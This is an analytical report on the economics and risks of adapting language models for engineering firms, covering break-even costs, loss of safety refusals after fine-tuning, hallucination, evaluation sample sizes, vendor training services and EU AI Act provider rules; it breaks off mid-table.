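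The two adapted models' skill did not extend to a closely related task. Wang and colleagues asked each model to describe a circuit in words and then rebuild it from its own description. GPT-5.4 rebuilt about 40 per cent of the new modules, and the adapted models rebuilt less than 2 per cent. General models also have limits in hardware design. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a complete hardware project from a specification, its code passed only 20.8 per cent of the checks.

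### How long an adapted model stays ahead

General models improve without any effort by the firm. On the harder modules, GPT-5.4 scored 54.1 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.2. An adapted model ten points ahead of GPT-5.4 would therefore be about ten points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The general models in the telecoms study were older than those available in December 2026, so the adapted model's ten-point lead in that study may already be smaller.

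An adapted model's advantage lasts longer when the work depends on unpublished knowledge, such as C3 AI's type system. With retrieval alone, the pass rate on tests involving that system was 11 per cent. Lorica reports that frontier models that could also use tools and work in several steps passed about 60 per cent of the same tests, but took roughly two minutes per answer. C3 AI sells systems built on its own adapted model, so it has an interest in showing the weaknesses of the alternatives.

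Even so, the rise from 11 to about 60 per cent shows how much a general model can gain by running code and correcting its mistakes. Two minutes is too long for completing code as an engineer types, but reasonable for a simulation script that would take the engineer an hour. A firm should therefore compare its adapted model with a general model that has documents and tools, as well as with one that answers from memory.

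*IteraSim RAG* (2026) cites evidence that FoamGPT, a model trained on 202 tutorial cases for the fluid-dynamics software OpenFOAM, can outperform much larger commercial models. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) argues for using general coding agents on such simulations, because a firm can start without training or hosting a model. OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning strengthens the case for using prompts, documents and tools instead of fine-tuning.

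### The break-even volume

A rented general model costs money for each query, while most of the cost of an adapted model is fixed. If V is the number of queries in a year, F the yearly fixed cost of adaptation, and c the cost of answering one query, the two options cost:

General model: V × c_general

Adapted model: F + V × c_adapted

Setting these equal gives the break-even volume:

V = F ÷ (c_general − c_adapted)

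F should include only the costs the firm would avoid by using a general model. A general model with retrieval also needs clean documents, an up-to-date index and tests, so the table counts only half of the time engineers spend building the firm's model. The table assumes that the model and its successors stay in use for three years.

| Extra cost of adaptation | Per year |
|---|---|
| Building: staff time ($90,000), expert examples ($86,400) and trial runs ($8,000), spread over three years | $61,000 |
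| One migration to a newer base model | $29,000 |
| One H100 rented all year at CoreWeave's list price | $54,000 |
| Total | $144,000 |

Once the firm has paid for the GPU, another query costs almost nothing until the GPU reaches capacity, so c_adapted is close to zero. A general model's cost per query depends on its price per token and the number of tokens used. Suppose each query uses 10,000 tokens, mostly retrieved passages, and 175 engineers work 240 days a year. The prices below are illustrative averages over input and output tokens.

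| API price per million tokens | Cost per query | Break-even queries per year | Per engineer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.01 | 14.4 million | 343 |
| $5 | $0.05 | 2.9 million | 69 |
| $10 | $0.10 | 1.4 million | 34 |
| $30 | $0.30 | 480,000 | 11 |

At $1 or $5 per million tokens, few engineers would type enough questions to justify an adapted model. Automated work could reach the necessary volume more easily, for example if software checked every new bug report or drawing. An agent that reads files and corrects its own code may also use hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task. If a task uses 200,000 tokens at $5 per million, it costs $1, and the break-even volume falls to 144,000 tasks a year.

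Differences in quality matter much more than these prices. If a wrong answer costs an engineer ten minutes, the firm loses about $16.70. The saving per query then becomes:

Saving = c_general − c_adapted + (difference in success rate × cost of a wrong answer)

Suppose the general model costs $0.05 per query and the adapted model is right five percentage points more often. The saving per query rises from $0.05 to $0.88, and the firm breaks even at about 163,000 queries a year, or four per engineer per day. If the adapted model is right five points less often, the firm loses money on every query. A firm should therefore measure how often a general model with retrieval fails on the firm's own tasks before building anything.

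### Idle hardware and shared base models

The firm pays the same rent for its GPU whether it is busy or idle. Engineers who work eight hours a day, 240 days a year, use it for at most 22 per cent of the hours in a year. Renting it only during those hours would cut the rent from $54,000 to about $12,000. At $0.05 per query, the break-even volume would fall from 2.9 million queries to 2.0 million, provided a GPU is available every morning.

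In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha fine-tuned a model with about 2 billion effective parameters to detect listings and messages that break Airbnb's payment rules. It matched the best frontier models in accuracy and typically answered in 35 milliseconds, compared with about 900 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. At thousands of requests a minute, the frontier models cost about a hundred times as much as the fine-tuned one. At October 2026 list prices, the frontier models were cheaper than a dedicated GPU only below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute.

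An engineering firm may never reach that rate. If 175 engineers each asked 50 questions a day, they would average only four a minute over the whole year. But Airbnb's requests are short and the model returns only a verdict. A long engineering query would cost more through an API, which would lower the threshold. The threshold includes only the cost of renting GPUs. Airbnb trained its model on hundreds of thousands of examples, far more than an engineering team could write by hand.

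Many adapters can share one base model, so adding tasks to the same GPU lowers the cost per task. Suppose a second task needs 400 expert examples at $75 each, which comes to $10,000 a year over three years, plus $4,000 a year for testing. If the GPU has room, the task adds no rent, and the expert examples account for most of its cost. At $0.05 per query, it breaks even at 280,000 queries a year, about a tenth of the volume the first task needed.

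A firm whose data must stay on its own machines has to compare a small adapted model with a large unadapted one instead. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that an 8-billion-parameter model costs 8 to 12 times less to run than a 62-billion-parameter one at the same response time. At low traffic, a general 70-billion-parameter model would still be cheaper, because it would need only two H100s, at about $108,000 a year, compared with $144,000 for the adapted model and its single GPU. But if traffic kept the small model's GPU fully occupied, a large model might need 8 to 12 GPUs for the same work, at $430,000 to $650,000 a year. Adaptation would then be far cheaper, provided that the small model's answers were as good.

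### The 2024 total-cost study

The best-known claim of large savings comes from NVIDIA. In *Assessing Economic Viability*, Sharma, Ene and colleagues (2024) compared the 70-billion-parameter ChipNeMo with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo on writing Tcl scripts for a timing-analysis tool. They concluded that ChipNeMo would cut total cost of ownership by about 90 to 95 per cent. In tests on about 50 tasks, engineers also rated its scripts the most accurate, at 79 per cent, against 70 for GPT-4 Turbo and 68 for Claude 3 Opus.

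The calculation assumes that 175 engineers each send 15, 30 or 50 queries a day for 120 working days, at 1,000 tokens per query. The prices used are $30 per million tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, $40 for Claude 3 Opus and $1 for ChipNeMo.

| Cost over six months | 15 queries a day | 30 queries a day | 50 queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | $9,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| Claude 3 Opus | $12,000 | $24,000 | $40,000 |
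| ChipNeMo | $508 | $808 | $1,208 |

The saving by these figures is 94 to 97 per cent, even larger than Sharma and colleagues claim. But the largest saving in dollars is only about $38,800, less than one engineer costs for three months. The percentage is so high because the calculation leaves out most of what an adapted model costs.

ChipNeMo's total includes $208 for training, which covers only the 120 million tokens about the timing tool, out of the 24 billion used in continued pretraining. At the same rate, the full run would cost about $40,000. The study also leaves out the cost of staff, data preparation and later updates. At $75 each, the 480 script examples that experts wrote for the original ChipNeMo would cost $36,000.

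The price of $1 per million tokens holds only if the GPUs are busy with other work whenever these engineers aren't using them. The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB and needs at least two 80 GB A100s. At the study's price of $2 per GPU-hour, reserving two for six months costs $17,520, even if nobody sends a query. The next table shows the API price above which ChipNeMo is cheaper.

| Costs counted for ChipNeMo | 15 queries a day | 30 queries a day | 50 queries a day |
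|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | $1.69 | $1.35 | $1.21 |
| With two reserved GPUs | $59 | $30 | $18 |
| With reserved GPUs, full training and script examples | $312 | $156 | $94 |

The figures are prices per million tokens. With all these costs included, ChipNeMo would have been more expensive than either general model at every workload in the study. This comparison overstates the cost for a company of NVIDIA's size, which can spread the training over several tasks, keep the GPUs busy with other work and use the model for longer than six months. A smaller firm with a single use for the model would pay the full cost.

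The table can also be used to redo the comparison at December 2026 prices. At $5 per million tokens, for example, an API would cost $5,000 at the highest workload. ChipNeMo would still save 76 per cent by the study's method, but the API would cost less than a third as much as the two reserved GPUs alone. If a current model used 20,000 tokens per task to read documents and correct its code, however, the same workload would cost $100,000, and the adapted model could again be cheaper if it solved the tasks with fewer tokens.

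### Dividing the work between models

A firm can use an adapted model for some tasks and other models for the rest. Thomson Reuters' own model handles only about 5 to 10 per cent of the computing for answers in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, according to Lorica's interview with its chief technology officer. It mainly reviews large collections of documents, such as the contracts of a company about to be bought. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and some smaller models, handle the rest. C3 AI likewise uses its adapted model for its own code, documentation and customer support, and lets customers choose other models for other work.

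The break-even formula counts only the queries that the adapted model handles. If the firm needs 2.9 million queries a year to break even and expects 10 million in total, the adapted model has to handle at least 29 per cent of them. The NVIDIA results suggest using the adapted model to write scripts for proprietary tools and a general one to summarise bug reports. If the bug reports are confidential, the firm can run an open-weight general model on its own machines.

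The firm can also let the adapted model try first and send only its failures to the general model. If the adapted model succeeds with probability a, the average cost per task is:

Cost = c_adapted + (1 − a) × c_general

The value of a is 0.888 for OceanCoder's parameter changes, so only about one task in nine would need the general model. For structural changes it is 0.113, so the firm should send these straight to the general model, since nearly nine in ten would end up there after a failed first attempt. Trying the adapted model first also requires an automatic check that detects wrong answers, because a program can run without errors and still simulate the wrong structure.

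A firm can save money by adapting only the small model that searches its documents and renting a general model to write the answers. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a search model on chip-design questions, and it found the right passages 30 per cent more often than a leading ready-made one. Tavakkoli, Paulk and colleagues (*OTel*, 2026) have released adapted search models for telecoms, along with language models that answer from the passages found. An adapted search model can be paired with any general model, so the firm can keep using it when a better general model comes out.

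## What adaptation can damage and what checking costs

Adaptation can improve a model's performance on an engineering task while causing damage that a test of that task would miss. The model may answer dangerous requests it used to refuse, get familiar facts wrong, or become confident in wrong answers, even if its training data were harmless. Firms can repair much of this damage cheaply once they find it, but finding it takes expert time, which usually costs far more than the training run.

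### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on robbing a bank. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this behaviour survives ordinary fine-tuning. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, mostly with LoRA on only 1,600 harmless examples. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 versions, the share of requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

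Training on general instructions with open-ended answers usually weakened refusals, while training on school mathematics or medical exam questions rarely did. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7 per cent of the harmful requests before training, 34 to 59 per cent after LoRA on general instructions, and at most 1.4 per cent after LoRA on the mathematics or exam questions. Full fine-tuning on general instructions raised the figure to between 54 and 84 per cent. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same mathematics problems substantially damaged the same model, so exam-style data may not be safe.

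The fine-tuned models could still recognise harmful requests. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the internal activations of each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. It separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions at the last token of the request. But the versions with weaker refusals kept a median of 38 per cent of the original separation at the last token before the answer, where the model computes its first word. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that training on harmless data disrupts the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it, which would explain why refusals are easy both to break and to restore.

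Engineering data can have the same effect. In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on telecoms questions and tested them on 125 expert-written harmful requests about networks. They also tested two public models with continued pretraining on telecoms text. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for some of these models, before and after adaptation and with three remedies.

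| Model and training | Original | Adapted | Refusals added | Projection | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 600,000 questions | 5.5 | 22.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 80 questions | 5.5 | 16.0 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, continued pretraining | 6.5 | 43.8 | 13.9 | 17.5 | 9.4 |
| Gemma 2B, continued pretraining | 5.5 | 50.0 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 8.7 |

The smallest training set had only 64 questions, yet it nearly tripled the share of unsafe answers. The two models with continued pretraining on telecoms text did worst. Djuhera and colleagues mostly blame the instruction tuning that followed, which included no examples of refusals. They did not test a model with the same instruction tuning and no telecoms text, so the two effects are hard to separate. Either way, a firm that starts from a base model has to train it to refuse harmful requests.

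The simplest remedy is to add harmful requests paired with polite refusals to the fine-tuning data. Djuhera and colleagues took these pairs from a public dataset, adding 2,500 to the largest telecoms dataset and 10 to the smallest. Adding 2,500 pairs to a fine-tuning stage as large as ChipNeMo's would raise its $280 computing cost by about $5.

The other two remedies change the adapter after training. Projection compares the developer's base and chat models to find how safety training changed the weights, then restricts the adapter's most divergent layers to changes of that kind. Merging blends those layers with an adapter trained on 1,000 safety examples. None of the remedies lowered accuracy on telecoms questions by more than 2.5 percentage points. The team chose the settings for projection and merging that gave the best trade-off, so those results may be slightly too favourable.

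### The study of three small models

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found smaller and less consistent damage. The study came out in August 2026, with a corrected version in September. Paramkusham adapted three chat models with 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters to healthcare, law and finance, using training data that were either clean or contained misleading statements. With four training methods and three random seeds, there were 216 runs, 54 of which only merged existing adapters.

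Training and testing took about 16 weeks on one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card with 11 GB of memory. Alderete and colleagues paid $88.60 for 109 hours on rented RTX 4090s, or about $0.81 an hour. At that rate, 16 weeks would cost about $2,200, though the newer card would finish sooner.

Paramkusham measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of probability a model assigns to the true answers among those listed. To detect refusals, a program searched for phrases such as "I cannot" in the answers to 200 harmful requests. The table gives both measures, in per cent, for ordinary QLoRA training on clean data.

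| Model and measure | Before | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, truthfulness | 53.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 47.5 |
| Gemma-2 2B, requests not refused | 1.5 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, truthfulness | 43.4 | 40.8 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, requests not refused | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| TinyLlama 1B, truthfulness | 37.4 | 36.7 | 37.0 | 35.5 |
| TinyLlama 1B, requests not refused | 100 | 97.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

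Gemma's truthfulness score fell by about an eighth after healthcare training, while Llama became slightly more truthful after training on law or finance. TinyLlama changed little, but it had refused no requests before training. In the other two models, the refusal rate fell by an average of 3.3 percentage points across clean and misleading data. The misleading statements made no consistent difference. Refusal results for the same setup differed by up to 8 points between seeds, and Paramkusham ran no significance tests, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

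None of the three safety methods reduced the number of harmful requests that Gemma and Llama answered:

- **Preference training** on pairs of better and worse answers had almost no effect, because the models barely learned to tell the two apart.
- **Safety replay**, which mixed safety data into the domain data, raised the share of requests not refused by 9.6 points on average. The rise was 45 points for Gemma on clean healthcare data. On clean finance data, three Gemma runs that differed only in their random seed failed to refuse 2, 15 and 70 per cent of requests.
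- **Merging with a safety adapter** changed refusals little but cost Gemma another 3.8 points of truthfulness.

The likely cause is the safety data, which consisted mostly of helpful answers. Training Gemma on those data alone raised the share of requests it did not refuse from 1.5 to 24.5 per cent. Djuhera and colleagues used explicit refusals instead, which worked. A firm should therefore read a sample of any dataset labelled as safety data before training on it.

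The first version of the study also contained a scoring error. It reported that Llama failed to refuse 70 per cent of harmful requests after legal training, when the correct figure was 10 per cent. The scoring program searched for phrases with straight apostrophes, but the model often wrote "can't" with a curly one, so the program missed many refusals. Reading a few dozen answers would probably have exposed the problem.

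### New facts and wrong answers

Fine-tuning on new facts can make a model worse at recalling old ones. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly, and that hallucination (confident but false output) rises in proportion to the number of these facts they learn.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 facts it could already reproduce and 8,000 it could not. They then tested it on other facts it could reproduce before training.

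| Training | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | not applicable | 96% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95% | 78% |
| Attention matrices only | 1% | 93% |
| Self-distillation | at least 93% | 91% |

In this version of self-distillation, the team briefly trained the model on familiar facts and froze a copy. Further training penalised the model when its probabilities moved away from the copy's. The copy also has to process every token, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. LoRA alone did little to protect old facts, leaving accuracy on them between 78 and 84 per cent.

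Training only the attention matrices suits a firm that wants to teach the model a format and supply the facts through retrieval. The same result may help explain why EnergyGPT's adapter, which also changed only the attention matrices, improved the model's writing much more than its factual quality.

Kaplan and colleagues attribute the damage to interference between similar names. Teaching the model about invented places with city-like names harmed its knowledge of real cities, but teaching it a million facts about random identifiers did almost no harm. Part numbers may therefore be safer to train on than new products whose names resemble existing ones, although the team did not test engineering terms.

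*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that hallucination increases when all the training material of one type is new to the model. Reintroducing a little familiar material late in training reduced it considerably. A firm training a model on a new tool's manual could therefore finish with some questions about other tools that the model can already answer correctly.

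### Confidence scores after fine-tuning

A firm can save review time by sending engineers only the answers in which the model has low confidence. This requires the model to be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its chance of being right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent on average but also raised calibration error by 13.1 per cent.

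It is hard to predict whether fine-tuning will make a particular model's confidence scores more or less reliable. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, and found that fine-tuning made confidence a worse guide to quality in 112 and a better one in 104. A firm that uses a confidence threshold should therefore set it again after every update, using questions with known answers.

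Label smoothing can limit overconfidence by training the model towards slightly less than full certainty about each token. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that it helps preserve calibration during fine-tuning but is much less effective in some models, depending on their internal width and vocabulary size.

### How EnergyGPT's developers built their test

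General tests of refusals and truthfulness do not measure engineering accuracy, so a firm also needs test questions from its own field. Chebbi and Kolade wrote or adapted EnergyGPT's 476 test questions and kept them out of the model's training data. Software can mark the true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. Two experts scored each answer to the 143 open-ended questions, using seven criteria that included correctness, technical level and coherence.

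Chebbi and Kolade also wanted to use language models as judges, so they first had 11 candidates and the two experts score the base model's answers to 118 questions. The experts differed by 0.4 to 0.8 points on average, depending on the criterion. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to their average score, with a mean difference of 1.1 points, but GPT-4.1 mini was better at ranking the answers. GPT-4 was off by nearly 3 points.

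Both chosen judges scored fluent but partly wrong answers too highly. When an answer contained plausible but invented numbers, the experts often scored its correctness low, while GPT-4.1 mini often gave it 7 to 9. GPT-4.1 mini overrated correctness by about 1.7 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4 had a milder version of the same bias, but penalised missing technical detail more than the experts did.

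This bias could inflate an adapted model's scores, because EnergyGPT's training improved its writing more than its factual quality. When choosing the judges, the team compared them with the experts only on the base model's answers, before training had improved the writing. The team therefore based its main results on the experts' scores, although both judges later ranked the three models' factual quality in the same order. A firm that relies on judges should compare them with experts again on the adapted model's answers.

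The two experts each rated the 118 calibration answers and 143 answers from each of three models, for a total of 1,094 ratings. At five minutes per rating and an assumed $100 an hour for engineers' time, the ratings would cost about $9,100, nearly six times the $1,600 list price of full training. Writing the 476 questions would cost extra.

### How many cases a firm has to check

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability p. The chance that n independent cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below p, the firm needs enough error-free cases to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

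n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The next table also gives the number of cases needed if the firm decides in advance to allow one or two errors.

| Errors allowed | Cases to show a rate below 1% | Cases to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

A model has to be much better than the 1 per cent target to pass reliably. With a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, it would fail the 299-case test about 78 per cent of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need an error rate of about 0.035 per cent. EnergyGPT got more than 10 per cent of its multiple-choice questions wrong, so the target is realistic only for narrow tasks, or for the final result after software and engineers have removed errors.

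The cost of one round of checking is the number of cases multiplied by the time per case and the hourly rate. The table uses rounded case numbers, $100 an hour and four updates a year.

| Time per case | 300 cases | Four updates | 3,000 cases | Four updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $2,500 | $10,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| 15 minutes | $7,500 | $30,000 | $75,000 | $300,000 |
| 60 minutes | $30,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 | $1,200,000 |

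A LoRA run on the firm's 2 billion tokens would cost at most about $490 at list price. Checking enough cases, at 15 minutes each, to show that the error rate is below 1 per cent would cost 15 times as much, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent would cost about 150 times as much. Four rounds of the 0.1 per cent test would cost more than the firm's first model.

The contrast is even greater for small projects. *Pramana* (2026) reports that each of its two QLoRA runs cost less than $1. *ImmigrationQA* (2026) reports computing costs of $29, including $10 for training, and a test of 101 questions. Even a perfect score on that test would show only that the model's error rate was below about 3 per cent.

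The yearly upkeep budget for the mid-sized firm allowed 40 hours to test each retrained model. At 15 minutes per case, that covers 160 cases, enough to show an error rate below 1.9 per cent if the model answers every case correctly. Checking 300 cases each quarter would add $14,000 a year.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but questions about the same manual are not, because one misunderstanding can make several answers wrong. With m questions per document and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the number of cases needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten questions per document and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the firm would need about 840 cases instead of 300.

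The test cases must also resemble real use. OceanCoder, the ocean-engineering model, did far better on small variations of known procedures than on documented engineering cases, so the firm would learn little about the harder tasks by testing only the easier ones. A random sample of engineers' actual requests makes a better test. If the firm uses the results to correct the model, it needs new cases for the next test, because good answers to the old ones no longer show how the model handles unfamiliar requests.

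Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only 80 per cent of wrong answers, the firm needs about 375 cases with no errors found, rather than 300.

### When testing takes more computing than training

*EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, September 2026), a study from the software company SAP, used about 180 GPU-hours to fine-tune models with LoRA and about 720 GPU-hours (30 GPU-days) to evaluate them. At CoreWeave's list price for a B200, training would cost about $1,500 and evaluation about $6,200. The evaluation figure slightly overstates the GPU cost, since part of the evaluation ran on older H200s, but the estimates leave out API charges for the model that played the user and judged the results.

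The models were learning to use software tools, for example to change airline bookings. Training was short because each training set came from at most 120 attempted conversations. Testing took much longer because each task was a conversation with several steps, and the team ran each task eight times for every version of six models. Even so, each benchmark had only 10 to 15 test tasks.

Evaluation costs less when answers are short and have one correct form. In *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), which fine-tuned models to extract merchants' names from payment records, training took about 462 GPU-hours and evaluation took 195. For an engineering firm, evaluating a model that sorts bug reports is likely to resemble this case, while evaluating an agent that runs design tools is likely to resemble SAP's.

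The extra computing did not make the results reliable. Abichandani and colleagues had people check 20 conversations that the automatic judge had scored as complete successes. Only 6 of 10 airline tasks and 4 of 10 device-management tasks were verifiably correct. Some of the others had loosely defined success criteria or missing details, and in three cases the judge was wrong.

### What software can check

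Checking can be much cheaper when software can test the result directly. A compiler detects invalid code, and a simulator can run a circuit on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected values. For chip layouts, a design-rule checker compares every shape with the manufacturer's minimum widths and spacings. At one minute each, 3,000 tests take 50 hours of machine time and hardly any of an engineer's time, although licences for commercial tools may add to the cost.

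Engineers still have to write the tests. Turning 300 cases into automatic tests would cost $30,000 if each took an hour. Checking the same cases by hand, at 15 minutes each, would cost $7,500 per update, so the automatic tests would pay for themselves after four updates. The saving is smaller if engineers often have to revise the tests or write new ones.

Simple checks that compare numbers with plausible ranges can catch some large errors in ordinary text. The fully trained version of EnergyGPT put world energy consumption in 2022 at about 5.6 trillion terawatt-hours, when the true figure was below 200,000. A range check would have flagged this error. Chebbi and Kolade plan to add such checks, and advise using the model in safety-critical work only under expert supervision.

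However, an incorrect design can pass an automatic check. A layout can satisfy every design rule and still contain the wrong circuit. A simulation can run normally with a wrong input, as the graphene simulation did with the wrong gas speed.

The SAP study had a similar problem with its rules. A language model had extracted the airline's rules from a policy document, and one rule wrongly barred passengers from exceeding their free baggage allowance, when the policy let them pay $50 for each extra bag. The study's software queried a database to confirm that the customers and bookings in each task existed, but this check could not reveal the mistake.

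Engineers therefore have to judge whether a calculation uses the right load case, whether a simplification is acceptable, which edition of a standard applies, and whether a failure summary leaves out something important. Success on automatically checked tasks, such as scripts run in a simulator, cannot replace this review. To show an error rate below 1 per cent for failure summaries, a firm needs about 300 summaries that engineers have checked and found correct.

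## Who can build such a system and answer for it

An organisation that relies on an adapted model must train it, supply the data, test the results, keep the model current and take responsibility for wrong answers. A university group can train a small model for less than $100, but usually only a large company can do all of this without help. A small firm can still take part if it limits the model to tasks whose results software can check, or shares the cost of data and tests with other firms.

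### What $88.60 paid for

Alderete and colleagues spent $88.60 on rented computing for their whole study of small models that recognise unsafe prompts. The main experiment took 45 of the 109 GPU-hours, and pilots, follow-up experiments and setup took the rest. The models had 400 million parameters and the task was unrelated to engineering, so this is the low end of what adaptation can cost.

On prompts similar to the training examples, the trained models scored between 78 and 85 per cent. A general model with 8 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as the trained models, scored 77 to 79 per cent without further training. The general model usually did better on unfamiliar prompts. The trained models flagged 27 to 66 per cent of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, while the general model flagged 2 to 3 per cent. A firm that tested only on familiar cases could have chosen a model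 that blocks many legitimate requests.

The bill also leaves out the cost of the data. The team used a public dataset of 33,416 examples that people had already labelled, with at least three labels per example. At one minute per label, a firm's engineers would need about 1,670 hours to label a dataset that large, which would cost $167,000 at $100 an hour. Someone would then have to check the dataset. In the public one, the team found that 219 of the 1,964 test examples also appeared in the training data, 34 of them with the opposite label.

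### Four kinds of organisation

The table gives a rough judgement of four typical organisations, using the costs worked out in earlier sections.

| | University group with one GPU | Small engineering firm | Large industrial company | Firm or state body that cannot send data outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Yes, adapters for models of about 8 billion parameters | Yes, on rented GPUs or through a training service | Yes, including full training of large models | Yes, but only on its own or approved machines |
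| Supply data | Mostly public text | A specialised archive, but few experts to write examples | Yes, once it has cleared the rights | Yes, but everyone who handles the data needs permission |
| Test | On public benchmarks, rarely on real projects | On narrow tasks, mainly those that software can check | Yes | Partly, because it cannot try rented models on its own cases |
| Update | Only while funding and staff last | The document index, but seldom the weights | Yes, several times a year | Yes, but slowly if each new model needs approval |
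| Bear liability | Little to bear if it only publishes research | Yes for work it signs, as far as its insurance allows | Yes | Yes, often with no supplier to share it |

A small firm's main problem is that it has few engineers to share the fixed costs, such as the cost of expert examples. For the mid-sized firm with 175 engineers, an adapted model cost $144,000 a year more than a general one, or about $820 per engineer. In a firm with 15 engineers, the same cost would be $9,600 each. Even if the adapted model were right five percentage points more often, each of those 15 engineers would have to ask it about 45 questions a day for the firm to break even, compared with four a day at the larger firm.

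An organisation that cannot send data outside may have plenty of money and experts, but it cannot give its own test questions to a frontier model, so it does not know how much quality it loses by running models on its own machines. It can write harmless questions that resemble the real ones and compare the models on those. It still cannot use a rented model to generate training examples from confidential documents or to mark confidential answers.

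### Amazon Nova Forge

Some model developers now sell deeper adaptation as a service, which gives customers access to training methods they would otherwise have to develop themselves. Amazon launched such a service in December 2025. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), customers can start from checkpoints, which are copies of a Nova model's weights saved earlier in training. They can also mix their own data with data Amazon has selected, and run reinforcement learning with scoring programs in their own environment.

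Continued pretraining is safer from an earlier checkpoint than from a finished chat model, and customers can mix Amazon's data with their own as replay. AWS told customers that this mixing prevents a model from losing general abilities such as instruction following, according to VentureBeat's *With Nova Forge, AWS gives companies a path to build foundation-class models*. Customers should still test for forgetting, since replay does not always prevent it.

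AWS charges an annual subscription and shows the price only to logged-in customers. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reports a price of $100,000 a year in *Amazon Steps Forward*. The customer also has to request access, wait for approval and set up training servers on Amazon's cloud, according to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*. AWS normally bills for such servers separately. For the mid-sized firm, the subscription alone would cost more than a third as much as its entire first model.

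The customer gets exclusive use of the finished model but apparently no copy of it. Info-Tech Research Group describes the model as a private service inside the customer's AWS account, and found no way in AWS's documentation to export the weights. The customer therefore depends on Amazon to keep running the model, as OpenAI's fine-tuning customers depended on OpenAI.

### Mistral Forge

The French developer Mistral AI launched its own service, also called Forge, in March 2026. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told VentureBeat that ordinary fine-tuning services are enough for a proof of concept, but that reaching the intended performance takes more advanced methods. Forge covers pretraining on the customer's documents, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using the same procedures Mistral uses to train its own models.

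A customer that trains on its own GPUs pays Mistral a licence fee but nothing for computing. Mistral charges extra to prepare data or send its scientists to work with the customer's team. The product page, Mistral AI's *Forge*, lists no prices, but it names the chip-equipment maker ASML, the telecoms company Ericsson and the European Space Agency among the customers. Another is DSO, a defence research organisation in Singapore, the kind of customer that may be unable to use an outside cloud.

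Ericsson used the service to adapt a Mistral coding model to an internal programming language. Salamanca said the company had been translating old code by hand, which took a year and required six months of training for each engineer. She said the adapted model makes this faster but gave no accuracy figures, and Mistral has an interest in presenting the project as a success. Still, an internal language is a good candidate for model training.

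Mistral says it sees none of the data when training happens on the customer's machines. The customer also holds the weights in that case, which gives it more control than Nova Forge does. The licence may still limit use of the weights after the contract ends, so a customer should check its terms. At launch, Mistral's Forge worked only with the company's own models, although Mistral plans to add others.

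Forge includes tools that detect a drop in quality after an update and restore an earlier version. These tools can help a firm repeat its tests, but the firm's engineers still have to write the test cases and decide which answers are right. Mistral's scientists may know how to train a model on pump specifications but not how to tell whether a pump is the right size.

### When a firm becomes the provider of a model

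The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers must document how they trained the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations.

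Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a firm that adapts somebody else's model could become the provider of the new version. As a rule of thumb, this happens if the firm's own training uses more than a third of the operations used to train the original model. The table compares this threshold with the main training stage of four projects.

| Project | Operations | Share of original training |
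|---|---|---|
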